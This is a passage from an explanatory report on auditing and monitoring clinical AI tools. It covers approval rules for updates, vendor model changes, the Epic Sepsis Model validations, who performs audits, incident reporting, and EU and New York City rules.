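A model can get steadily worse even if every update passes its test. Tests usually allow a small loss, partly because a new version may trade a little sensitivity for better specificity. These losses can add up if the hospital or manufacturer compares each version only with the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where the same thing can happen when researchers compare each new drug with the last one approved.

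In a simulation, a manufacturer proposes 200 updates one after another. Each update lowers either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raises the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one falls. The test accepts a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improves, so each update can look acceptable on its own. But two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower.

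In a second simulation, the first version was weak, and the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each simulation.

| Rule for approving an update | Proposals that keep getting worse | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
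| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation later updates could still lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Only the strictest rule, which also corrected for repeated testing, did well in both.

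The strict rule delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation under the strict rule, compared with 79.0% when the manufacturer released every update immediately.

Drift is a more serious problem, because the rule's guarantee assumes that the patients and data stay the same. When Feng and colleagues made the relative performance of the versions change over time, sensitivity averaged 68.7% under the strict rule and 71.2% with no updates. Some versions passed because they were briefly better, but later became worse. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval rules for this situation, which hospitals usually face when they update a model because of drift. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic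 tests handling the updates in between. If the manufacturer has kept every approved version, the reviewers can run them all on data from recent patients and see whether an older one now works better.

### When a vendor changes the underlying model

Many generative tools send patient information to a general-purpose language model that another company runs. If that company replaces the model, the tool may behave differently at every hospital the next day, even though the tool's manufacturer has changed nothing. Hospitals then have no chance to test the new model in silent mode or release it on one ward first, and they cannot roll back if that company has withdrawn the old model.

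In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and does not change policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device may change because its manufacturer updates it, its model keeps evolving, or an outside vendor updates the underlying model. The FDA is considering controls that range from having the manufacturer record the change in its quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change.

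The manufacturer would remain responsible for evaluating the finished device, whoever makes the change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes one possible method, in which the manufacturer repeats the tests from the original authorisation and compares the results. This would detect a large decline, but, like any comparison with the first version, it could pass a device that had lost later improvements.

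The manufacturer first has to know that something has changed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that current quality rules require new testing when a manufacturer changes a device's design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect vendor updates.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends that manufacturers negotiate with vendors for advance notice of updates and the right to stay on a fixed version. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, also proposed in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a fixed set of tests every night. Nightly tests could limit the harm from an unannounced change to about a day if they cover the task that has become worse. Because a generative model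 can answer the same question differently each time, the manufacturer would need to run each test several times to tell an update from ordinary variation. Staying on a fixed version prevents unannounced changes until the vendor retires that version.

PCCPs are a poor fit for these changes because a manufacturer cannot describe in advance what a vendor's next language model will do, as it can with retraining its own sepsis model. It could instead specify the tests that any replacement must pass, but the FDA has not yet decided how PCCPs should handle such updates.

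The FDA also proposes voluntary master files, in which vendors would give it confidential information about their models, including commitments about updates. Device manufacturers could refer to a file in their applications without seeing its contents, but the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The discussion paper acknowledges that vendors have "limited incentive to disclose" the information.

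The FDA could also accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar exchange but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. For a tool that depends on a vendor's model, the exchange would make sense only if monitoring could detect a bad update quickly and the manufacturer could stop using it.

Few authorised products have faced these problems so far. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc combines a conversational model with a fixed treatment protocol. Many tools that hospitals already use, such as those that draft clinical notes, may fall outside the FDA's authority. For those tools, a hospital may have to protect itself through its contract, including by requiring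 notice of model changes and enough time on the old version to test the new one.

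## What does an external audit examine, and what can it find?

Auditors start by working out how a system could harm patients in the setting where a hospital uses it, whereas monitoring and release tests check for faults that somebody expected. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure that both developers and outsiders can follow. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a process could fail and ranks them by risk.

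### Auditing a hip-fracture detector

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a neural network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues audited it before any hospital used it, in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They had developed the network themselves, so the audit was not external, but outsiders could take the same steps. The network was excellent by the usual measure, AUROC, scoring 0.994 on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

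Auditors begin with the scope, which states what the tool is for and what it should achieve. This network was meant to find fractures in emergency patients so that the hospital could admit them sooner and order fewer unnecessary scans. The scope should also state which patients the tests left out. The developers had excluded X-rays showing metal implants, which made up 27% of the hip X-rays they collected. A hospital would have to keep such X-rays away from the network or test it on them separately.

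Next, the auditors map how an image reaches the model, who sees the result, and who might catch an error. They score each possible failure for severity and frequency, and use the combined score to decide what to test first. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Auditors can also score how easily staff would notice a failure, but this team left that out because most of the failures would have been hard for staff to notice. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score only ranks risks and does not measure safety.

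After collecting the test data, the model's version history and any earlier evaluations, the auditors look for patterns in the errors. The network got about 10 of the 400 X-rays (2.5%) wrong. A radiologist who reviewed them noticed that several showed abnormal bones, caused by conditions such as Paget's disease. The team then labelled every hip with abnormal bones or joints and found that the network was wrong on half of them. Since the network made only about 10 errors, this group contained at most about 20 X-rays. Even with 20, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Liu and colleagues advise confirming such findings in a larger sample.

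Auditors also check a model's performance on groups of patients chosen in advance, such as women or older people, and on groups that matter for the particular task. Liu and colleagues cite a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87. It scored 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung, but only 0.77 on those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis. Auditors can also deliberately alter the inputs. Researchers who did this to a COVID-19 detector found that the left and right markers on an X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead it.

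Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the hip network on 81 X-rays from Stanford. The AUROC was still 0.980, but the original threshold no longer gave the same balance between missed fractures and false alarms.

The final report lists the failures, the test results and the resulting decisions. Developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, exclude some patients or stop using the tool. For the hip network, the auditors recommended closer monitoring of deformed hips, and possibly excluding them if further evidence confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital stops using a tool. The risk scores become a baseline for the next audit.

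### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

A test of the Epic Sepsis Model shows what outsiders can find in a system that hospitals already use. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, built the model to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, but few outsiders had tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

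Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received antibiotics in time. Only 183 did not, which is one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

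The gap between the two sets of figures came largely from how each side defined sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or a laboratory test. A model tested this way can get credit for predicting sepsis that the doctor already suspects. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and did not count alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

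Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" setup without the tuning each hospital must do first. It argued that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses needed a higher one. Epic also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

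Michigan used the threshold of 6 on its own wards, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. It also could not have improved the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, but the benefit to them has to be weighed against the work of responding to nearly 7,000 alerts.

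*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports later research in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. One likely reason is that its inputs included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treating an infection.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. The company had begun work on it in February 2021, months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version still addressed several of the paper's criticisms. It used the international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals could retrain it on their own patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

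This time, outsiders found similar or better figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, they found the threshold in each one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

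| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version also depended less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

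The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of the total.

The results also depend on what the auditors count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version in silent mode at three hospitals near Boston, without adjustment to local patients. When the researchers judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as clinicians would see them, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24.

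Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts to reduce the workload, but an early false alarm could then silence a later, correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

The definition of sepsis also matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham. Across three standard definitions, the number of visits involving sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. Under the consensus definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for people admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home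 from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and including them probably made the model's task look easier.

Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, so the 2021 results remained relevant to them.

### A routine audit for collapsed lungs

Few hospitals can study tens of thousands of stays, and auditing AI tools that read images usually requires someone to check the images. The Royal College of Radiologists offers a protocol for auditing an AI tool that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from an actual audit. The department first runs the tool in silent mode, compares its results with the radiologists' reports, and has experts settle the disagreements.

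Suppose a department does this for 5,000 X-rays. The AI and the radiologists both report a collapsed lung on 40. The AI alone reports one on 20 more, of which the experts confirm 4. The radiologists alone report one on another 10, all of which the experts confirm. That makes 54 confirmed cases. The AI finds 44 of them, a sensitivity of 81%. Of its 60 positive results, 44 are correct, or 73%. It also finds 4 cases that the radiologists miss. The College divides these 4 by the 54 confirmed cases to get an "enhanced detection rate" of 7%.

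The College also describes a simpler audit, in which staff check only the X-rays the AI flagged. That would give the 73% figure but would not reveal any of the 10 cases the AI missed.

Even the fuller audit cannot detect a collapsed lung that both the AI and the radiologist miss, because it counts an X-ray as correctly cleared when the two agree that it is clear. Six such cases would lower the AI's true sensitivity to 73%. To find them, experts would have to re-read the X-rays that both had called clear, and only about one in 820 would contain a missed case.

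Once clinicians can see the AI's results, the department repeats the audit. It also checks whether emergency doctors now note collapsed lungs before the radiologist's report arrives, which would suggest that the tool speeds up recognition. The College gives a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% as an example of a warning sign, but how serious this is depends on the number of cases. If each audit covers 100 cases, a rise from 3 disagreements to 8 could easily be chance, but a rise from 12 to 32 in audits of 400 cases would be hard to dismiss as chance.

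A British teleradiology company, which reads scans for hospitals remotely, runs routine audits. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes how 30 radiologists there checked a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Each auditor looked at the scan before seeing the original report and the AI's result, which reduced the risk of copying either. Nobody audited their own reports. But only one auditor reviewed each scan, so no second reader could correct an auditor's mistakes.

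### What different levels of access reveal

How much auditors can learn depends on what the manufacturer and the hospital let them see.

| Access | What auditors can find | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for test cases | Error rates, weak groups, unsuitable thresholds | Faults in live data and in how staff use the tool |
| Logs and patient outcomes | Missed patients, late data, alerts that came after treatment | Why the model makes its errors |
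| The model and its training data | Reliance on misleading clues, patients missing from training | How the tool performs in everyday care |

A hospital could discover the problem with the threshold by running the hip network on its own X-rays and checking only the outputs, which is often called a black-box audit. Liu and colleagues think output access provides most of the benefit of full access, and they want developers to offer it to every user. But the test cases have to resemble the hospital's patients, and clean test images will not reveal a faulty connection to the live system.

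The sepsis evaluations depended on logs and outcomes. The Michigan researchers could show, without the model's code, that it missed two-thirds of cases. To tell whether its warnings came before or after doctors began treatment, they needed the time of each score and each treatment, and the model would have looked much better without those times.

Full access to a model helps auditors explain its errors and predict new ones. *Toward universal representations of the living* suggests a test for models that read medical images. Auditors leave the model unchanged and train a second, simple model to predict from the first model's internal data which hospital or scanner an image came from. If the predictions are usually right, the first model has kept information about the image's source that it might use as a shortcut, and further tests are needed to find out whether it does.

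Liu and colleagues give low priority to accessing the training data itself, because a neural network can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly in use. They would rather have a description of how the developers collected the data and which patients it includes. Companies can share this description without giving away the data, and it could show a children's hospital, for example, that a model was trained only on data from adults.

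### Why a modest audit misses rare errors and small groups

If an error occurs in 1% of cases, an audit of 300 randomly chosen X-rays has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it occurs in one case in 1,000, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditors would need about 3,000 X-rays for a 95% chance. In a department that reads 100,000 X-rays a year, that error would affect about 100 patients. One example may not be enough, because auditors usually need several to recognise a pattern.

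Small groups of patients raise a similar problem. To estimate a model's sensitivity, p, to within a margin d, auditors need roughly this many patients who have the condition:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Tuttle and colleagues found that the new sepsis model caught 62% of all cases at a threshold of 25, but only 35% of cases in patients under 34. To measure a sensitivity of about 35% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, auditors need 88 young patients with sepsis. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays but included only 54 such patients. At that rate, finding 88 would take about 52,000 stays, or four months of records from all three hospitals.

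A random audit of 1,000 stays would include about 33 patients with sepsis, of whom only two would be under 34. The model could catch or miss both by chance. With 54 cases, the plausible range for the younger group's sensitivity is about 24% to 49%, which is wide but low enough to show a real difference from the overall figure. The AUROC would not have revealed the problem, because it was 0.87 for the younger patients and 0.86 overall. The model ranked younger patients well, but most of those who had sepsis scored below the threshold.

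Auditors can use their time better by choosing cases deliberately. The hip study used equal numbers of X-rays with and without fractures, although only 14% of the emergency X-rays showed one. This gives a better estimate of sensitivity for the same number of images, but it makes positive results look more reliable than they are. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of hips with fractures and 95% of hips without fractures. Then 95% of its positive results would be correct in an evenly split sample, but only 76% would be correct in the emergency department.

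Checking many small groups also produces false alarms, just as repeated monthly tests do. Liu and colleagues therefore use such results as a guide to which patients to study next.

### Later dates, other hospitals and benefit to patients

An audit describes a system only during the period it covers. The data in the 2021 Michigan study ended in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 reached the United States. Sepsis alerts then rose sharply across 24 US hospitals, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients. Michigan suspended its alerts. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in the new version's performance over nearly six months, but it could still decline later.

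Results from one hospital may not apply to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the old version, covering 922,754 cases, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes similar variation among nine hospitals. In the table of four health systems, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory could use 37 to catch the same share. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients.

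Measuring accuracy also does not show whether patients benefit. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new version reduced deaths. In the 2021 dispute, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to 4% lower mortality from sepsis, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That study did examine a patient outcome, but other improvements in care could also explain the lower mortality.

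A model with modest accuracy can still help, as the Epic Deterioration Index seems to have done at Stanford. An accurate alert may achieve nothing if doctors have already started treatment. To measure the benefit, a hospital has to compare patients whose clinicians receive the alerts with similar patients whose clinicians do not.

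## Who audits, and what makes an audit independent?

An auditor's independence depends on who pays, who grants access and who controls the results. Researchers at the University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model without Epic's help because the university's hospital already had the model's scores and the patient records. They could also publish an unflattering result. A consulting firm hired by a manufacturer may have full access to the model but no right to publish. Whether an audit helps patients also depends on who can force a repair, and the Michigan researchers could not make Epic change its model.

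| Auditor | Who usually pays | Who grants access | Who sees the result | Who can force a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer for the model, hospitals for patient data | The manufacturer, and regulators when rules require it | The manufacturer can make the repair itself |
| Hospital | The hospital | The hospital for its records, the manufacturer for the model | The hospital | The hospital can stop using the tool, but may need the manufacturer to fix it |
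| Outside firm | The client | The client | The client, unless a law or contract requires publication | The client decides |
| Accreditor | The hospital, through fees | The hospital | The hospital; the public sees only the status | The accreditor can withhold its approval |
| Academic researchers | A university or a research grant | Usually a hospital | Everyone, if they publish | Nobody, though publicity may help |
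| Regulator | Taxpayers and industry fees | The law | The regulator, and the public in part | The regulator can order a recall or restrict sales |

Manufacturers know their products best and can repair them, but they bear the cost of any fault they find. Few have looked for evidence that their devices help patients. The FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices by December 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials. Three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde partly blames financial incentives, since a manufacturer can usually sell a device without such a trial. Manufacturers' associations also oppose new monitoring rules and told the FDA that existing quality rules were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to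 monitor AI-assisted devices*.

A hospital has a stronger reason to find errors that harm its patients, but its managers may not want to learn that they bought the wrong tool. Its findings also tend to stay in-house, so other hospitals using the same product can't learn from them. Joint projects can help spread the findings. Twelve US health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, which makes diagnostic AI, to share evidence and lessons about governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). The consortium's results will be more convincing if the hospitals are free to publish findings that Aidoc dislikes.

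An outside firm has no stake in the product, but it may want the client to hire it again. The client can also influence the audit by choosing what the firm tests. A firm that tests a sepsis model only on intensive care patients may report the model's accuracy for them correctly but miss that it fails in the emergency department. A contract can reduce these problems if it fixes the tests in advance, guarantees payment whatever the result and lets the firm publish its findings.

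Academic researchers can choose their own questions, but they have no duty to examine a particular product or to re-examine it after an update. Publication is also slow. The Michigan team's paper appeared in 2021, about 20 months after its data ended.

Disputes over access can stop any outsider from auditing a system. Manufacturers want to protect their code, and hospitals have to protect patient records. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes what is in effect a periodic black-box audit, retesting systems without showing hospitals the code or manufacturers the patient data.

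### Certificates for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has a voluntary certification that covers how a hospital governs its AI. It does not certify individual products. The certification grew out of guidance that the Joint Commission published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. CHAI's playbooks give practical steps for following the guidance.

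The seven-part guidance calls for hospitals to set up policies and a governance structure, protect privacy and tell patients about AI, secure their data, monitor the quality of their tools, report safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff. A reviewer can therefore ask who is responsible for the sepsis model and how often the hospital checks it, but even good answers would not show what share of sepsis cases the model catches.

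Certification is still useful if it leads hospitals to do checks they would otherwise skip. But a hospital that fails to get a voluntary certificate can carry on as before. CHAI's members also include companies that sell AI, so these companies help write the steps hospitals follow to supervise it. They know a lot about how the tools fail but have little reason to favour steps that would make their own products look bad.

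On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched the newest scheme of this kind, which it describes as the first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. It will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, testing before use, staff training and continuous performance monitoring. Facilities will have to keep an inventory of their AI tools, including some that the FDA does not regulate.

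The American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI* describes the College's earlier scheme, ARCH-AI, in which facilities attested to their own compliance. The College promises an independent assessment under its new scheme. Like the Joint Commission's scheme, it accredits the facility, not the product. But it calls for local testing and monitoring, so an assessor who examines the results as well as the policy could find a tool that performs badly. The College also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor how well their AI performs.

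### ECRI's contract with the FDA

ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, will monitor AI devices in hospitals for the FDA. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, mentioned the contract at a conference on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December.

ECRI will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of US hospitals, which will supply 12 months of data on how the devices perform in use. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the contract. A public website with performance dashboards will show the results to regulators, manufacturers and hospitals.

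Most of this does not exist yet. In November Schabacker was still looking for hospitals, and he gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that recruitment will run until March 2027 and that the dashboards will come later.

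The arrangement avoids some of the usual conflicts of interest. The FDA pays, so ECRI does not depend on the manufacturer whose device it is examining, and a public dashboard would make it harder to hide a bad result. But ECRI needs hospitals to volunteer their data. Those that do may have better staff and data systems than most, so their results could make a device look more reliable than it is elsewhere. ECRI also cannot order a repair itself, though it can pass its findings to the FDA, which has that power.

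Pooling data from several hospitals could reveal changes too small for any one of them to detect. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same sepsis model and each has 100 sepsis cases a month. The model's sensitivity falls from 80% in the first half of the year to 78% in the second. A single hospital would compare two groups of 600 cases, and a 2-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. All 20 together would compare two groups of 12,000 cases, and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

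Twelve months is a short time for detecting slow drift, though. EuroSCORE's predictions moved away from the true death rate over a decade. For a model that predicts events over the next year, such as Clalit's, a year of data would barely include the first complete outcomes.

An earlier FDA project is a reason for caution about the timetable. In 2012, Congress told the agency to look actively for safety problems in devices, using sources such as patient records and insurance claims. The FDA was only launching the system in 2024, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The GAO, Congress's watchdog, reported that year that the system would begin with just two devices.

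### Why incident reports miss silent errors

Until such monitoring works, the FDA relies heavily on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that manufacturers, hospitals and patients send to a database called MAUDE. An AI error reaches the database only if someone notices that an output was wrong, suspects the device and decides the event is worth reporting.

Silent errors are seldom reported. A clinician at Michigan who noticed one case that the Epic Sepsis Model had missed could not tell from that case how often the model missed others. MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, cannot be used to calculate the rate either, because it does not record how many times people used a device without trouble.

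Babic and colleagues linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, and a handful of products accounted for most of them. The number of reports doesn't show whether the other products are safer or their errors are harder to see.

The reports that do arrive often contain too little detail to show whether AI contributed to the problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%) and could not tell in another 148 (34%). For example, a report that a monitor "gave a wrong reading" may not show whether the fault was in the sensor, the model or the way a nurse attached the monitor.

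*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Poor input data was the most common contributor, and 16% of the events harmed a patient. Problems with how people used the device made up 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as the other events. Reports like these can help a manufacturer fix a bad connection or a confusing screen, but they are much less likely to reveal that a model's sensitivity has fallen by 5 percentage points.

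*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to the FDA's request for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in practice. The American Hospital Association wants reporting systems to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms, as 24x7 reports. A new category would make reports easier to sort, but staff would still have to notice the error first.

ECRI has tried to collect more of these reports itself. In August 2026 it added AI to its Problem Reporting Network, a free, confidential service started in 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can report a suspected AI error whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. The network also accepts reports about tools that may fall outside the FDA's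 authority, such as software that drafts clinical notes.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. When asked whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 31% said they had, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. About 9% (11 people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not be typical, so we can't use it to estimate how common errors are. But more than a third of these people, whose job is to know about such errors, could not say whether they had seen one, and a reporting network will miss any errors they miss.

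### European duties and their dates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, puts more of the work on manufacturers. They must collect and analyse data on each device throughout its life. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if a patient has died or their condition has seriously and unexpectedly worsened, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

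Another rule in the regulation suits drift better. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. In principle, this covers a model whose errors are individually minor but increasingly common. The rule works only if the manufacturer counts the errors, which requires hospitals to supply the true outcomes.

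The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most clinical AI. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must actively collect data on how the system performs throughout its life. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*, hospitals must follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents. They must keep the logs for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think that a system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

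Manufacturers will still report most serious incidents involving AI in medical devices under the device rules. They will report separately under the AI Act only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. This spares them from reporting the same injury twice, but hospitals will need to know which rules apply to each event.

The main duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only after a significant change to their design. A hospital could therefore use an unchanged model for years before the new duties apply, even though its performance can still drift. The device rules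 continue to apply in the meantime.

Once the duties apply, breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a European Commission study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Many hospitals monitor their tools only occasionally, so the delay may give them time to prepare, but it also leaves patients without the extra protection until the duties apply.

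### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such a tool only if it has been audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to build or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor beyond the audit fee.

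These rules define independence more clearly than most medical schemes do, but the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets that definition, so one that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

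Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used a covered tool. They called this situation "null compliance".

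Enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Candidates rarely know that software has scored them, so they have little chance of noticing an error.

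An employer also has reasons not to publish an audit. A published audit that shows bias could help a rejected candidate sue, while an employer that publishes nothing is unlikely to face a penalty. An unfavourable audit does not oblige the employer to stop using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Medicine has a similar weakness. Dennstädt and colleagues note that European law classifies medical software partly by the purpose its manufacturer states. A company may therefore face fewer checks if it sells a tool for summarising records than if it says the tool helps with diagnosis, even if doctors would use it the same way. Regulators could reduce the problem by examining how hospitals use such tools and publishing a list of those that need an audit, so that a missing audit would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

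## Can a clinician reliably override a wrong output?

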